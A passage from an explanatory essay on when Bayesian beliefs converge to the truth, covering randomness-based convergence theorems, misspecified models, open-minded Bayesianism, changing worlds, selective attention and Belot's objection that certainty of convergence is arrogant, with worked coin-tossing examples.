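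The definition relies on tests. A test is a computable list of increasingly demanding patterns, where the nth pattern has a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it fits every pattern. For a fair coin, the nth pattern could be heads on each of the first n prime-numbered tosses. A sequence with heads on every prime-numbered toss fails this test, however irregular the other tosses are. A sequence is Schnorr random if it passes every test in which the probabilities of the patterns are also computable. Martin-Löf randomness is stricter because the sequence must also pass the tests whose probabilities are not computable.

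Huttegger and colleagues proved that the observer's estimates converge to the truth for every quantity in a broad class exactly when the sequence is Schnorr random according to her prior. If she fails to learn something in this class, the sequence must contain a pattern that a computer could detect and that she had thought practically impossible. This explains the exceptions, but her prior may still be bad. If she is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and it is really fair, a typical sequence of tosses will be nonrandom according to her prior, because half the tosses will be heads.

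Huttegger and colleagues also ask whether a computer could calculate how fast she will converge. A rate of convergence gives, for any margin of error, a number of observations after which her estimate will always stay within that margin. For some random sequences, each quantity in the class has a rate that a computer could calculate, though different quantities may need different programs. For a fair coin, however, these sequences have a total probability of 0. The paper leaves open whether the other random sequences have computable rates too.

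For a larger class of quantities, there are cases in which every sufficiently random sequence has at least one quantity that the observer will learn but for which no program can calculate a rate of convergence. The proof builds the halting problem into the quantity to be estimated. No program can solve this problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, in general. The result is consistent with the figure of 571 tosses for the 60% coin, because that figure is an estimate for average luck, not a guarantee about a particular sequence.

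The 2026 paper by Huttegger and colleagues does something similar for weak merging. Suppose Alice and Bob both have computable priors and give every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability. Before each toss, we measure the KL divergence of Alice's forecast from Bob's, and add up the results. A sequence is Martin-Löf random according to Alice's prior exactly when this total is finite for every Bob whose prior is close enough to hers. "Close enough" means that the average, under Alice's probabilities, of the number of bits by which her probability for the data exceeds Bob's never goes above some fixed limit.

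Suppose Alice is certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Bob gives this a prior of 0.001. Bob meets the condition, because by Hutter's argument their total disagreement, averaged over all the sequences Alice considers possible, can't exceed 9.97 bits. The new theorem adds that the total is finite on each individual sequence that is random by her standards, though it doesn't give a single limit for all of them.

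Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer could use to make predictions. In 1978 he proved that forecasts based on this prior almost surely approach the true probabilities for any computable process. Huttegger and colleagues report that this convergence fails for some Martin-Löf random sequences, and that nobody has yet worked out exactly which sequences it holds for.

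### How long is the long run?

A common complaint about all these theorems is that they promise success only in an infinite future that nobody will see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* answers it with limits for finite amounts of evidence. The simplest ones apply when the true hypothesis allows an outcome that its rival rules out. Suppose one theory implies that protons very occasionally decay, and another implies that they never do. If the first is true and each of m independent experiments has a probability of at least δ of detecting a decay, the probability that they refute the second theory is at least

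1 − (1 − δ)^m

With 19 experiments and a 10% chance in each, this is 86.5%.

Most evidence makes a hypothesis less probable without ruling it out. For such cases, the encyclopedia gives a lower bound of the form 1 − ψ/n on the probability that n observations will favor the truth by at least a chosen ratio. The number ψ depends on that ratio and on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ. For the 60% coin, a standard calculation of this kind shows that 2,000 tosses have at least a 90% chance of providing enough evidence to raise a credence from 0.001 to 0.99. The actual chance is about 99.94%.

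These results don't depend on the observer's prior, because they are about likelihood ratios. They hold even if she sometimes revises her prior, as scientists do, provided she doesn't keep lowering her odds on the truth too quickly. For the 60% coin, halving those odds every 34 tosses would be enough to cancel the evidence.

The reply refutes the claim that convergence theorems apply only at infinity, but it doesn't show that we will have enough evidence for the questions we care about. For any number of observations, some prior is too small for them to overcome. Someone who gives the 60% coin a prior of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ will need about 34,000 tosses to reach even odds. Such a prior is hard to take seriously, but convergence is also slow when a rival hypothesis is very similar to the truth. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, an observer who gives that hypothesis a credence of 0.001, and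 the rest to a fair coin, needs nearly six million tosses to reach 0.99. When there are many hypotheses, she has to wait until she has eliminated the rival most like the truth.

The theorems are also about the number of observations, not the number of years. At one toss per second, 571 tosses take less than ten minutes. If each US presidential election provided as much evidence about a theory of politics as one toss of the 60% coin, the same change of mind would take almost 2,300 years.

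## When do beliefs settle on something false, or never settle?

Someone who needs 2,300 years of elections to change her mind is still getting closer to the truth. In other situations, more evidence doesn't help, or it makes people surer of something false.

### The truth has a prior of zero

Somebody who is certain that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has broken Cromwell's rule, so no number of tosses will change her mind. She could have avoided this by spreading just 1% of her credence evenly over every possible bias. If half the tosses landed heads, that 1% would grow to 50% after about 360 tosses and to 99% after about 600.

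More often, a hypothesis has a prior of 0 because nobody has thought of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that the standard theory has no way to add a hypothesis proposed partway through an inquiry. Keeping back 1% doesn't solve this, because the reserve covers only coins with a fixed chance of heads. If a machine makes the results alternate between heads and tails, the observer will become sure that the coin is very nearly fair.

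### The evidence can't separate the hypotheses

Belot imagines a coin that is a nickel, a dime or a quarter and lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, which makes six hypotheses. Tosses can show which way the coin is biased but, as with the question about the Denver mint, they can't favor one denomination over another with the same bias.

An observer's credence about the denomination may still change, which can look like learning. Suppose she considers the two biases equally probable, and assumes that 80% of coins biased towards heads are quarters but only 10% of those biased towards tails. She starts with a credence of 0.45 that the coin is a quarter. As the tosses reveal a bias towards heads, this rises to 0.8 and stays there. The 0.8 is the proportion she assumed at the start, and if the coin is a dime, her credence has moved further from the truth. Someone who swapped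 the two percentages would end up at 0.1 after the same tosses.

She needs a different kind of evidence, such as a look at the coin. She can at least anticipate the problem, because she knows that her hypotheses about the coin's denomination make identical predictions.

### Infinitely many possible outcomes

With infinitely many possible outcomes, having the truth in the support of the prior no longer guarantees convergence. Freedman showed, as Belot reports, that for any two hypotheses there is a prior that has the first in its support but will almost surely lead to near-certainty in the second when the first is true.

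For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, reports the number of tosses, and starts again. The report is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on without limit. An observer gives most of her credence to the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. She divides the rest among hypotheses that give almost the same probabilities as the fair coin but cap the number of tosses at some limit k. These hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as k increases, so the truth is in her support.

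However, she gives the higher limits absurdly little credence. A limit of k gets 1/2^(4^k), which is 1/16 for one toss, 1/65,536 for two and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for three:

- After 1,000 reports, the longest wait will probably have been about ten tosses, which refutes every lower limit. The remaining ones had a combined prior of roughly 2^−1,000,000.
- The false hypothesis has lost an average of only 0.415 bits per report compared with the fair coin, or 415 bits in total.

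The false hypothesis is therefore favored by about a million bits. Further reports will only increase this margin, because longer waits keep refuting the hypotheses that most resemble the truth.

Her prior is contrived, but it shows that similarity can be measured in the wrong way. The hypotheses with limits give nearly the right probability to each outcome, but they rule out outcomes that the truth allows, so the KL divergence of the truth from any of them is infinite. In 1965, the statistician Lorraine Schwartz proved that beliefs of this kind converge to the truth if the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses within every positive KL divergence of the truth, however small.

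Freedman's remedy was a class of priors he called tail-free. In this example, the observer would have one opinion about the chance of heads on the first toss, an independent opinion about the chance of heads on the second toss if the first lands tails, and so on. Each step is then an ordinary problem with two outcomes, which she can solve if her opinion covers every possible chance.

This remedy is fragile. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that the guarantee can fail if the observer mixes a tail-free prior with a single hypothesis, such as a favorite theory, to which she gives positive credence.

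Belot cites Freedman's proof that, by one topological standard, a typical prior has every hypothesis in its support but converges to the truth for only a "meagre" set of them. A meagre set is a union of a sequence of sets that are each full of gaps, and topologists regard such sets as negligibly small. But nobody picks a prior at random, and some priors for this problem converge whichever hypothesis is true. Statisticians' rule of thumb is that full support is enough for convergence if the hypotheses differ only in a finite number of adjustable quantities.

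Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gave more natural examples of failure. Someone measures a quantity without knowing how the measurement errors are distributed. Even if she uses the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, her beliefs can fail to converge to the truth. *The second coming of Cauchy* describes a version in which she centers this prior on a Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak but produces extreme errors much more often than the normal distribution.

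Her prior has every possible distribution of errors in its support. But unless measurements repeat exactly, her calculation gives much the same result as if she knew that the errors followed the Cauchy distribution. Suppose that they really cluster tightly around +10 and −10, equally often. The Cauchy curve has only one peak and fits best when it is centered near one of the clusters, so her credence concentrates about 9.95 units above or below the true value, depending on which cluster has had more measurements so far. This happens even if she knows that errors are symmetrical about zero, from which she could have inferred that the true value lies midway between the clusters.

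### Every hypothesis is false

In many fields the truth is almost never among the hypotheses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi write that a researcher could identify a fully correct model before seeing the data, "but we have never seen it" (quoted in Autzen, 2017, *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*).

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of an observer's hypotheses is true, her credence concentrates, under certain conditions, on the one closest to the truth, as measured by the smallest KL(truth‖hypothesis). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

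Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer is certain that it lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time. The KL divergence of the truth is 0.126 bits from the first hypothesis and 0.029 from the second. Each head adds 1 bit to her log odds on 60%, and each tail takes away 0.807 bits. Half the tosses land heads, so on average she gains

½ × 1 − ½ × 0.807 = 0.096 bits per toss

which is the difference between the two divergences. If her prior for 60% was 0.001, she needs 16.6 bits to reach 0.99, and with average luck this takes about 172 tosses. Luck matters a great deal at first, and after 172 tosses there is still about a 30% chance that she favors the other hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses she will almost certainly be more than 99% sure of 60%.

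If she hears about the 172 tosses all at once, her Bayesian surprise is 9.8 bits. She is now nearly certain of a false hypothesis that she had given a probability near zero. Beforehand, she would have given this at most about one chance in a thousand, and less than one in 98,000 if the 60% hypothesis was false. Neither limit applies here, because both assume that one of her two hypotheses is true. Her forecasts have still improved, and she now loses 0.029 bits per toss instead of 0.126.

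The hypothesis nearest to the truth by KL divergence can differ from the one we would call nearest. Suppose a coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000, and the observer thinks it must be either two-headed or fair. She will probably become almost certain that it is two-headed, which is nearly right. Then the first tail will refute that hypothesis, and she will believe from then on that the coin is fair.

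Once someone's beliefs have settled, she can use surprisal, but not Bayesian surprise, to detect that her model is wrong. In the earlier example, if she has become sure that the chance of heads is 60%, she expects an average surprisal of 0.971 bits per toss, but a fair coin gives her 1.029. After 10,000 tosses she will have seen about 5,000 heads instead of the 6,000 she expected, a shortfall of 20 standard deviations. She can notice this only by checking her forecasts against the results, a step that isn't part of Bayes' theorem.

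### Two falsehoods equally near the truth

If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the observer may never settle on either. Suppose she thinks a fair coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Every head adds 0.585 bits to her log odds on 60%, and every tail subtracts the same amount, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails she has seen. The size of this difference tends to grow with the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 91% chance that she is at least 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other.

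But a fair coin almost surely keeps returning to equal numbers of heads and tails, so she will keep switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, at longer and longer intervals. When she first becomes 99% sure that the chance of heads is 60%, she thinks there is only about a 1% chance that she will ever be 99% sure that it is 40%. If such reversals keep happening, she has good reason to suspect that all of her hypotheses are false. Berk's paper also includes an example in which beliefs never converge.

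Autzen discusses a version of this puzzle from evolutionary biology. An observer gives equal credence to a coin being biased towards heads and to its being biased towards tails, and within each hypothesis she spreads her credence evenly over the possible biases. The coin is fair. After a large number of tosses, her credence in a heads bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, although one might hope that it would approach one half.

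This is because her credence depends on how many standard deviations the number of heads is above or below half. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, it is one standard deviation above, and her credence in a heads bias is about 84%. More tosses don't make such a deviation rarer, so however long she continues, there is a 10% chance that she will end up more than 90% sure of a heads bias.

Autzen counts this against the Bayesian approach, since he thinks strong confidence in a false model should become less probable as data accumulate. I find the complaint only partly convincing. The observer does learn that the coin is very close to fair, and she has trouble only with a question whose two permitted answers are both wrong. Autzen accepts that she would notice this if she looked at her credences about the exact bias. His modified version is more worrying, because if she also rules out every bias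 within some margin of one half, her credence in a heads bias is equally likely to end up near 0 or near 1.

### When the average is better than any hypothesis

In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed that misspecification can do worse damage in curve fitting, one of the most common tasks in statistics. Their standard model assumed that the random errors were equally variable everywhere, but some data points were much noisier than others. A simple curve in the model would have predicted best, but as the sample grew, credence moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted worse.

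Beliefs can settle on something false, or never settle, because an average of several false hypotheses may predict better than any of them alone. If an observer gives equal credence to a 30% and a 70% chance of heads, she forecasts heads with probability 0.5. That is correct for a fair coin, whereas either hypothesis alone would do worse by 0.126 bits per toss on average. With only two hypotheses, random variation in the tosses soon shifts her credence toward one of them, but with a great many, her credence can stay for a long time on bad hypotheses whose errors cancel out.

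Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise every likelihood to a power less than 1, called the learning rate, and choose a rate that would have worked well on the data so far. A learning rate of ½ halves the bits of evidence from each observation, so the observer who took 172 tosses to become 99% sure of the 60% hypothesis would take about 344. Slower learning wouldn't help her, because she has no better hypothesis to find, but it does help when a good hypothesis is available and loses probability too quickly under the standard method.

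### No prior covers everything

An obvious response to all these problems is to include every hypothesis from the start. In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that no computer could do this. Take any method that calculates a probability for the next toss from the tosses so far. We can construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Before each toss, calculate the method's probability of heads.
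2. If it is at least one half, make the next result tails. Otherwise, make it heads.
3. Repeat forever.

The method never gives the actual result of a toss a probability above one half. The sequence follows a definite rule, because a computer could generate it by running the method and choosing the result the method rates less likely each time. The method must have given this rule a prior of 0. With a positive prior w, the probability it gave to all the results so far would always be at least w. But that probability is at most 1/2ⁿ after n tosses, which eventually falls below any positive w.

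The sequence that an observer fails to learn can be very simple. Suppose she starts with equal credence in every bias of a coin, so that after h heads in n tosses she gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The construction makes the next result heads if this probability is below 1/2, and tails otherwise. The probability is 1/2 at the start, so the first result is tails. It is then 1/3, so the second is heads, and after that it is 1/2 again. The results therefore alternate between tails and heads forever, and she never learns the pattern. She can add it to her hypotheses, but the same construction will then produce another sequence that she can't learn. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's universal prior, but only because no computer can calculate that prior.

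The alternative is to start with a few hypotheses and add others as people think of them. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea as open-minded Bayesianism. In their theory, the observer can reserve some credence for a "catch-all", the claim that the truth is something nobody has yet proposed, and take the prior of each new hypothesis from this reserve.

Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an observer who adds new hypotheses as they are proposed will converge to the truth once the true hypothesis is among them. She will if the number of new hypotheses is finite, but she may not if false ones keep arriving, even though the true hypothesis has a positive prior.

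The danger comes from hypotheses that people make up to fit the data. Suppose an observer correctly believes that a coin is fair and has seen 20 tosses. Someone now proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads next. Under this hypothesis, the past tosses had a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,048,576 for a fair coin. Even if the observer gives the hypothesis a prior of 0.001, its posterior is 0.999.

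The next toss may refute the hypothesis, but somebody can then propose another. The forecaster's limited reserve of prior probability doesn't stop this, because she can give each new hypothesis half of what remains, and the proposer only has to wait for more data. He needs one extra toss each time the prior halves. If this goes on forever, her forecasts will never settle at 50%, even though she had the right answer from the start.

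Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The observer treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did, so its initial credence is the prior she takes from the reserve. They proved that once someone proposes the true hypothesis, the observer's forecast for the next observation almost surely approaches the true probability, whatever other hypotheses arrive.

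The drawback is that a good theory gets no credit for old evidence either. Newton's law of gravity would have gained nothing from explaining Kepler's laws, because astronomers already knew them. A true hypothesis proposed late also has to start from its prior. If someone proposes the 60% coin after 10,000 tosses and the observer gives it a probability of 0.001, with the rest on a fair coin, she will need about 571 more tosses to reach 0.99.

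### The world changes

So far the truth has stayed the same. Suppose instead that a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 1,000 tosses, and then someone secretly replaces it with one that lands heads 10% of the time. After 2,000 tosses, an observer will have seen about 1,000 heads. If she assumes that there is only one coin, and began with equal credence in every bias, she will be about 95% sure that the chance of heads is between 0.478 and 0.522, which is far from the truth for either coin.

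She has also become hard to surprise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, complain that Bayesian surprise declines with experience, making a learner increasingly "stubborn". Their example is the J particle, which lasted unusually long for its kind. One such observation would hardly have changed physicists' beliefs about how long those particles usually last. This seems to me a problem with the hypotheses rather than the measure. A physicist who had given even a small probability to a new kind of particle could have been very surprised.

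Similarly, the observer of the coin can include the possibility of a change. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, consider a world that has a fixed probability c of changing before each observation. After a change, everything she has learned is out of date and her initial beliefs apply again. They define the Bayes Factor surprise of an observation as

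S = probability under her initial beliefs / probability under her current beliefs

This is the likelihood ratio for "the world has just changed" against "it hasn't". The prior odds on a change are m = c/(1 − c), so by Bayes' theorem her credence that a change has just happened is

mS/(1 + mS)

She then takes a weighted average of two sets of beliefs. One comes from adding the new observation to everything she knew, and the other from starting afresh with the new observation alone. The second gets a weight equal to her credence that the world has just changed.

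Suppose she started with equal credence in every bias, which gave tails a probability of 0.5. After 98 heads in a row, that probability has fallen to 0.01. Someone replaces the coin before one toss in a hundred. If the next toss lands tails, S is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and her credence in a replacement is (50/99)/(1 + 50/99), or about 34%. Her probability of tails on the following toss rises from about 1% to about 24%. If she had ruled out replacements, it would have risen only to 2%. If replacements happened before one toss in ten, the same tail would make her 85% sure of one.

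When the Bayes Factor surprise is large, she should therefore discount the past, and she can use its size to work out by how much. However, Wang and colleagues object that the measure depends heavily on the initial beliefs, which can be hard to choose. If she had originally expected 90% heads, S would have been 10 instead of 50. The exact calculation also becomes harder over time, because she has to keep track of every moment when the last change might have happened. Liakoni and colleagues propose several approximations for this reason.

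An observer who allows for change never becomes certain, even if the world turns out to be stable. If the coin is two-headed and nobody ever replaces it, she will still give tails a probability of at least 0.5% on every toss, because she allows a 1% chance of a new coin and assigns half of that to tails. Her error never disappears, whereas someone certain that the coin would stay the same would eventually have almost none.

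### Noticing only part of the evidence

Convergence theorems also assume that a person takes account of all her evidence. Nobody can, because there is too much of it. Missing some of it at random would only slow convergence, but which evidence people notice often depends on what it shows. In a model of "ideological Bayesians", this can make people's beliefs diverge even if everything they notice is true and they apply Bayes' theorem correctly.

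Suppose a mayor makes 100 decisions. Each has an even chance of being expensive and, independently, an even chance of being popular, and everyone knows this. A critic always notices when a decision is expensive. When it isn't, nothing about the cost catches her eye, and she notices only whether the decision is popular. A supporter always notices when a decision is popular, and otherwise notices only whether it is expensive. With 25 decisions of each of the four kinds, they reach these estimates:

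| Decisions | True number | Critic's estimate | Supporter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Popular | 50 | 50 | 75 |

The critic knows of 50 expensive decisions. She didn't notice whether the other 50 were expensive, so she gives each an even chance and expects 75 expensive decisions in total. She and the supporter started with the same credences and watched the same mayor, but she is practically certain that more than 55 of the decisions were expensive, while the supporter gives this a probability of about 6%.

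The critic's credences are not a martingale. Before each decision, she gives it a 0.5 chance of being expensive. Afterwards, her credence is 1 if it was expensive and 0.5 if it wasn't, which averages 0.75. She mistakenly treats her failure to notice a cost as uninformative. Given her habits, that failure proves the decision was cheap, and she would get the right answer if she took this into account.

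A weaker habit has a smaller effect of the same kind. If she checks the cost of 90% of expensive decisions and half of the cheap ones, she will estimate that 60 out of 100 were expensive. More evidence makes this worse, because after 1,000 decisions she will be far more confident that the share is about 60%.

She could avoid the error by deciding in advance to record the cost of every decision. Correcting it afterwards is harder, because she would have to know how her attention works, and people often don't. We can't tell from the model how much real polarization arises this way, but it does show that two people can disagree permanently even if both have reasonable priors, understand Bayes' theorem and hold no false beliefs about any single event.

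## Is it arrogant to be certain of reaching the truth?

The mayor's critic never suspects that her estimate is wrong, but she would have got it right if she had used all her evidence. Belot argues that even an ideal Bayesian has a similar blind spot, which he calls orgulity, an old word for pride. By Lévy's theorem, her credence in any claim about an infinite sequence of observations converges to the truth with probability 1 under her own prior. So before she has seen anything, she must be certain that she will end up with the right answer. Belot thinks some questions are too hard for this certainty to be reasonable.

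### Will the tails ever stop?

Suppose a machine prints an endless sequence of heads and tails, and an observer wants to know whether the tails will eventually stop. Every finite record fits both answers, because the machine could go on to print only heads or keep printing a tail now and then. Belot's other examples include whether the sequence will repeat the same pattern forever. He sets a low standard for success, requiring only that the observer's credence eventually stays on the correct side of one half.

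With some priors, an observer's answer to a question is fixed before she sees any data. If she is certain that the machine simulates a fair coin, for example, she gives a credence of 0 to the tails ever stopping, and no record can change this, even though she considers every finite record possible. Belot calls a prior open-minded about a question if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some continuation would bring her credence in a yes answer to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

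An observer with an open-minded prior might give credence 0.5 to the machine simulating a fair coin forever and 0.5 to its eventually switching permanently to heads. If it switches, the probability is 1/2 that it does so before the first toss, 1/4 after one toss, 1/8 after two, and so on. If toss number t lands tails, the odds that the tails will eventually stop fall to 1 to 2^t. It then takes t + 1 heads in a row to raise the odds to about 4 to 3 in favor.

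Someone who knows her prior can exploit this. He prints a tail, then heads until her credence passes one half, then another tail, and so on forever:

| Tosses so far | Latest results | Credence that the tails will stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tail | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 heads | 0.58 |
| 4 | A tail | 0.06 |
| 9 | 5 heads | 0.57 |
| 10 | A tail | 0.001 |
| 21 | 11 heads | 0.57 |
| 22 | A tail | 0.0000002 |
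| 45 | 23 heads | 0.57 |

The tails fall on tosses 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on. They become rarer but never stop, so the right answer is no. Yet her credence keeps rising back above one half.

Belot proves that every open-minded prior has sequences like this, which he says "flummox" it. If a prior isn't open-minded, then after some record no continuation can move its owner's credence across one half. Both answers are still possible at that point, so some continuations make her permanently wrong. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and any finite record can be the start of such a sequence.

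She could try to repair her prior by giving a credence of 0.001 to the exact sequence in the table. By toss 21 she would be 99.9% sure that this was the sequence, so the trick would no longer work. But her new prior is also open-minded, so a different sequence will make it fail. Methods that don't use probabilities also fail on some sequences, and Belot objects only to Bayesians' certainty that they won't fail.

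### Typical, with probability zero

Belot also argues that these failures are typical for an open-minded prior. He defines "typical" using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. Two sequences count as close if they agree for a long time before they differ.

A set of sequences is nowhere dense if we can continue any finite record in a way that rules out every member of the set. An example in *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024) amounts to the set of sequences whose results come in matching pairs, such as two heads, then two tails, then two more tails. There are as many of these as there are sequences altogether, but one mismatched pair rules them all out. A set is meagre if we can build it by combining the nowhere dense sets in a finite or infinite list. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible, and call a property typical if its exceptions form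 a meagre set.

If an observer's prior is open-minded, we can continue any record until her credence has crossed one half more than ten times. The sequences on which it crosses at most ten times therefore form a nowhere dense set, and the same is true for every other number of crossings. The union of these sets contains every sequence on which her credence eventually stops crossing one half. She can succeed only on those sequences, so her successes form a meagre set, and in this sense failure is typical.

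We can also picture this as a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of results, of any finite length, to a sequence. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a certain set, and the second wins otherwise. The second player has a strategy that guarantees a win if and only if the set is meagre. According to Belot, Stefan Banach proved a version of this theorem. If the set contains exactly the sequences on which the observer succeeds, the second player wins by making the observer's credence cross one half on every turn.

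The observer herself, however, considers such reversals very improbable. After the tail on toss 22, her credence that the tails will eventually stop is about one in 4.2 million. By the limit on reversals, the probability she gives to that credence ever returning to one half is at most one in 2.1 million. Each further return is even less probable, and the probability that the returns go on forever is 0.

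The conflict between probability and topology also arises with an ordinary fair coin. The proportion of heads tends to one half with probability 1, but the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set. In the game, the second player can keep the proportion from settling by adding 99 heads for every result so far, and then 99 tails for every result so far.

Belot prefers the topological standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. A prior always assigns probability 0 to its own failures to reach the truth, however many there are, so someone who holds that prior can't use this probability to check whether her confidence is reasonable.

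### What does Belot object to?

Suppose a person compares several priors, picks the one that seems best suited to the question, and still thinks there is some chance that it will mislead her forever. Her doubt seems sensible, but a standard Bayesian can't have it, because her credences are the probabilities given by her chosen prior, and these assign probability 0 to being misled forever. Belot concludes that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism because they forbid "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

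The theorems make a Bayesian certain of learning the answers only to questions that the complete sequence of tosses would settle, which don't include whether the coin is a nickel or a dime. Belot complains that she can't distinguish the easy questions in this group from the hard ones. She is exactly as sure of learning whether the tails will stop as she is of learning the coin's bias.

Belot discusses two ways to dismiss the problem. One is to treat the failures as far-fetched skeptical scenarios, like the possibility that life is a dream. But observation can never rule out a typical skeptical scenario, whereas it will eventually refute any false hypothesis about which sequence the machine is printing.

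The other is to say that rational people don't have open-minded priors. Belot answers with the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles irregularly. An astronomer records, second by second, which of two points on its surface is nearer to Saturn's center, and she wants to know whether the record will repeat forever. She suspects that the motion is chaotic, but chaotic motion can look regular for a long time, and regular motion might have a very long cycle. It would be strange if, to be rational, she had to let some finite record settle the matter, whatever came afterwards.

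Banning open-minded priors wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of snow each day, and it snows on exactly the days when she put the chance below 50%. Her forecasts are badly miscalibrated, but every Bayesian forecaster gives probability 0 to being permanently miscalibrated in this way. Belot shows that such failures are topologically typical for every prior, open-minded or not.

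### Nobody can be open-minded about everything

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger replies that open-mindedness about one question requires a closed mind about others. To be open-minded about every question, an observer would have to give every sequence a positive credence. But at most ten sequences can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. We could therefore list every sequence with a positive credence, and there are too many sequences for any list to include them all.

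A closed mind can also be reasonable. Suppose someone tosses a coin whose chance of heads must be a fraction, and she gives every fraction from 0 to 1 some credence. Once she has seen both a head and a tail, she is certain that the results will never become constant, which seems reasonable because only a two-headed or two-tailed coin could make them constant.

Both points are correct, but Belot needs only one question on which an open mind is reasonable, and the machine that may switch to heads seems to be one. Huttegger himself says this isn't decisive.

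Huttegger puts more weight on the fact that nobody makes infinitely many observations. If the observer considers every finite record possible, each record she could see is the beginning of some sequences on which she succeeds and others on which she fails. She could never tell from her evidence which kind she is watching. He therefore suggests treating two claims as the same if the prior gives probability 0 to their differing in truth value. Because the prior gives probability 0 to her failing, the claim that she fails is then the same as a contradiction, and convergence has no exceptions.

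This probably doesn't answer Belot. Finite records can't distinguish "the tails will stop" from "the tails will never stop" either, yet Huttegger's method keeps these two claims apart for our observer because she gives both a positive credence. The method removes her failures because her prior gives them a probability of 0, which is what Belot objects to. For an observer with a different prior, it might remove a different set of sequences.

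*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) takes nearly the opposite approach and adds detail to the theory. It uses nonstandard analysis, a rigorous theory of infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Suppose a fair coin is tossed an infinitely large number of times, and an observer wants to know whether the last toss will land heads. Her credence stays at 0.5 through every toss she could ever reach and jumps to 0 or 1 only at the end.

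In ordinary mathematics, a sequence of credences converges exactly when, for any given size of change, it makes only finitely many changes that large. In the nonstandard theory, a sequence can meet this condition without converging. Huttegger proves that the observer will almost surely change her mind noticeably only finitely many times. But she expects her credence to approach the truth at some finite stage only if she thinks she will learn practically nothing new from the infinitely late tosses. Otherwise she assigns a noninfinitesimal probability to failure.

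This allows a sensible kind of modesty, since she can say that no evidence she will ever get could settle a particular question. But an endless sequence has no last toss, so the question has changed. Huttegger accepts that the standard theorem is still true, and anyone who asks the original question in the original theory must still be certain of success.

### Is topology the wrong standard?

Cisewski and colleagues criticize Belot's use of topology. They think his argument depends on two requirements. The first is never to give a meagre set probability 1, and the second, which is stricter, is to give every meagre set probability 0.

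Anyone who is sure that a coin is fair breaks the first requirement, because she is certain that the proportion of heads will converge to one half. Anyone who thinks that only the numbers of heads and tails matter, and not their order, also breaks it, because she is certain that the proportion will converge to some value. It would be odd to call all these people arrogant.

An observer who obeys the second requirement must be certain, before the first toss, that the proportion of heads will swing forever between values arbitrarily close to 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1, because the sequences in which it doesn't are a meagre set. She will be just as certain after seeing a million tosses with about half of them heads. The requirement was meant to prevent dogmatism, but it makes her dogmatic about an ordinary question of frequency.

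The topological standard can also favor a closed-minded observer. An observer who is sure that the machine simulates a fair coin always answers that the tails won't stop. She is wrong only about the sequences in which they do stop, which form a meagre set, so she typically succeeds, while the open-minded observer typically fails. If topological size measured how well a prior is likely to do, Belot's argument would be a reason to prefer the closed-minded observer.

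Cisewski and colleagues seem right that topological size is a poor guide to credences. But Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, philosophers who have defended a version of Belot's argument before answering it, reply that Belot never endorses requirements as strong as these. On a weaker reading, Belot uses the topology only to illustrate how hard the question is, and objects that rationality shouldn't require certainty of success on such a hard question. Showing that topology makes bad rules for credences doesn't refute that objection.

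Cisewski and colleagues also propose their own account of modesty, in which scientists with rival opinions are modest if new facts can resolve their disputes. They use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging to say when this happens. If two people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, their disagreement can show that one of them was immodest.

This standard is useful for a scientific community, but it concerns whether observers come to agree, not whether each is certain of reaching the truth. Suppose two observers of the machine disagree about how soon it is likely to switch, though both consider every switching time possible. Enough shared evidence will bring their forecasts together, so they may well count as modest by this standard. Yet each is certain from the start that she will learn whether the tails stop.

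### Giving up countable additivity

Lévy's theorem depends on countable additivity. This rule requires that, for any list of mutually exclusive possibilities, even an infinite one, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists.

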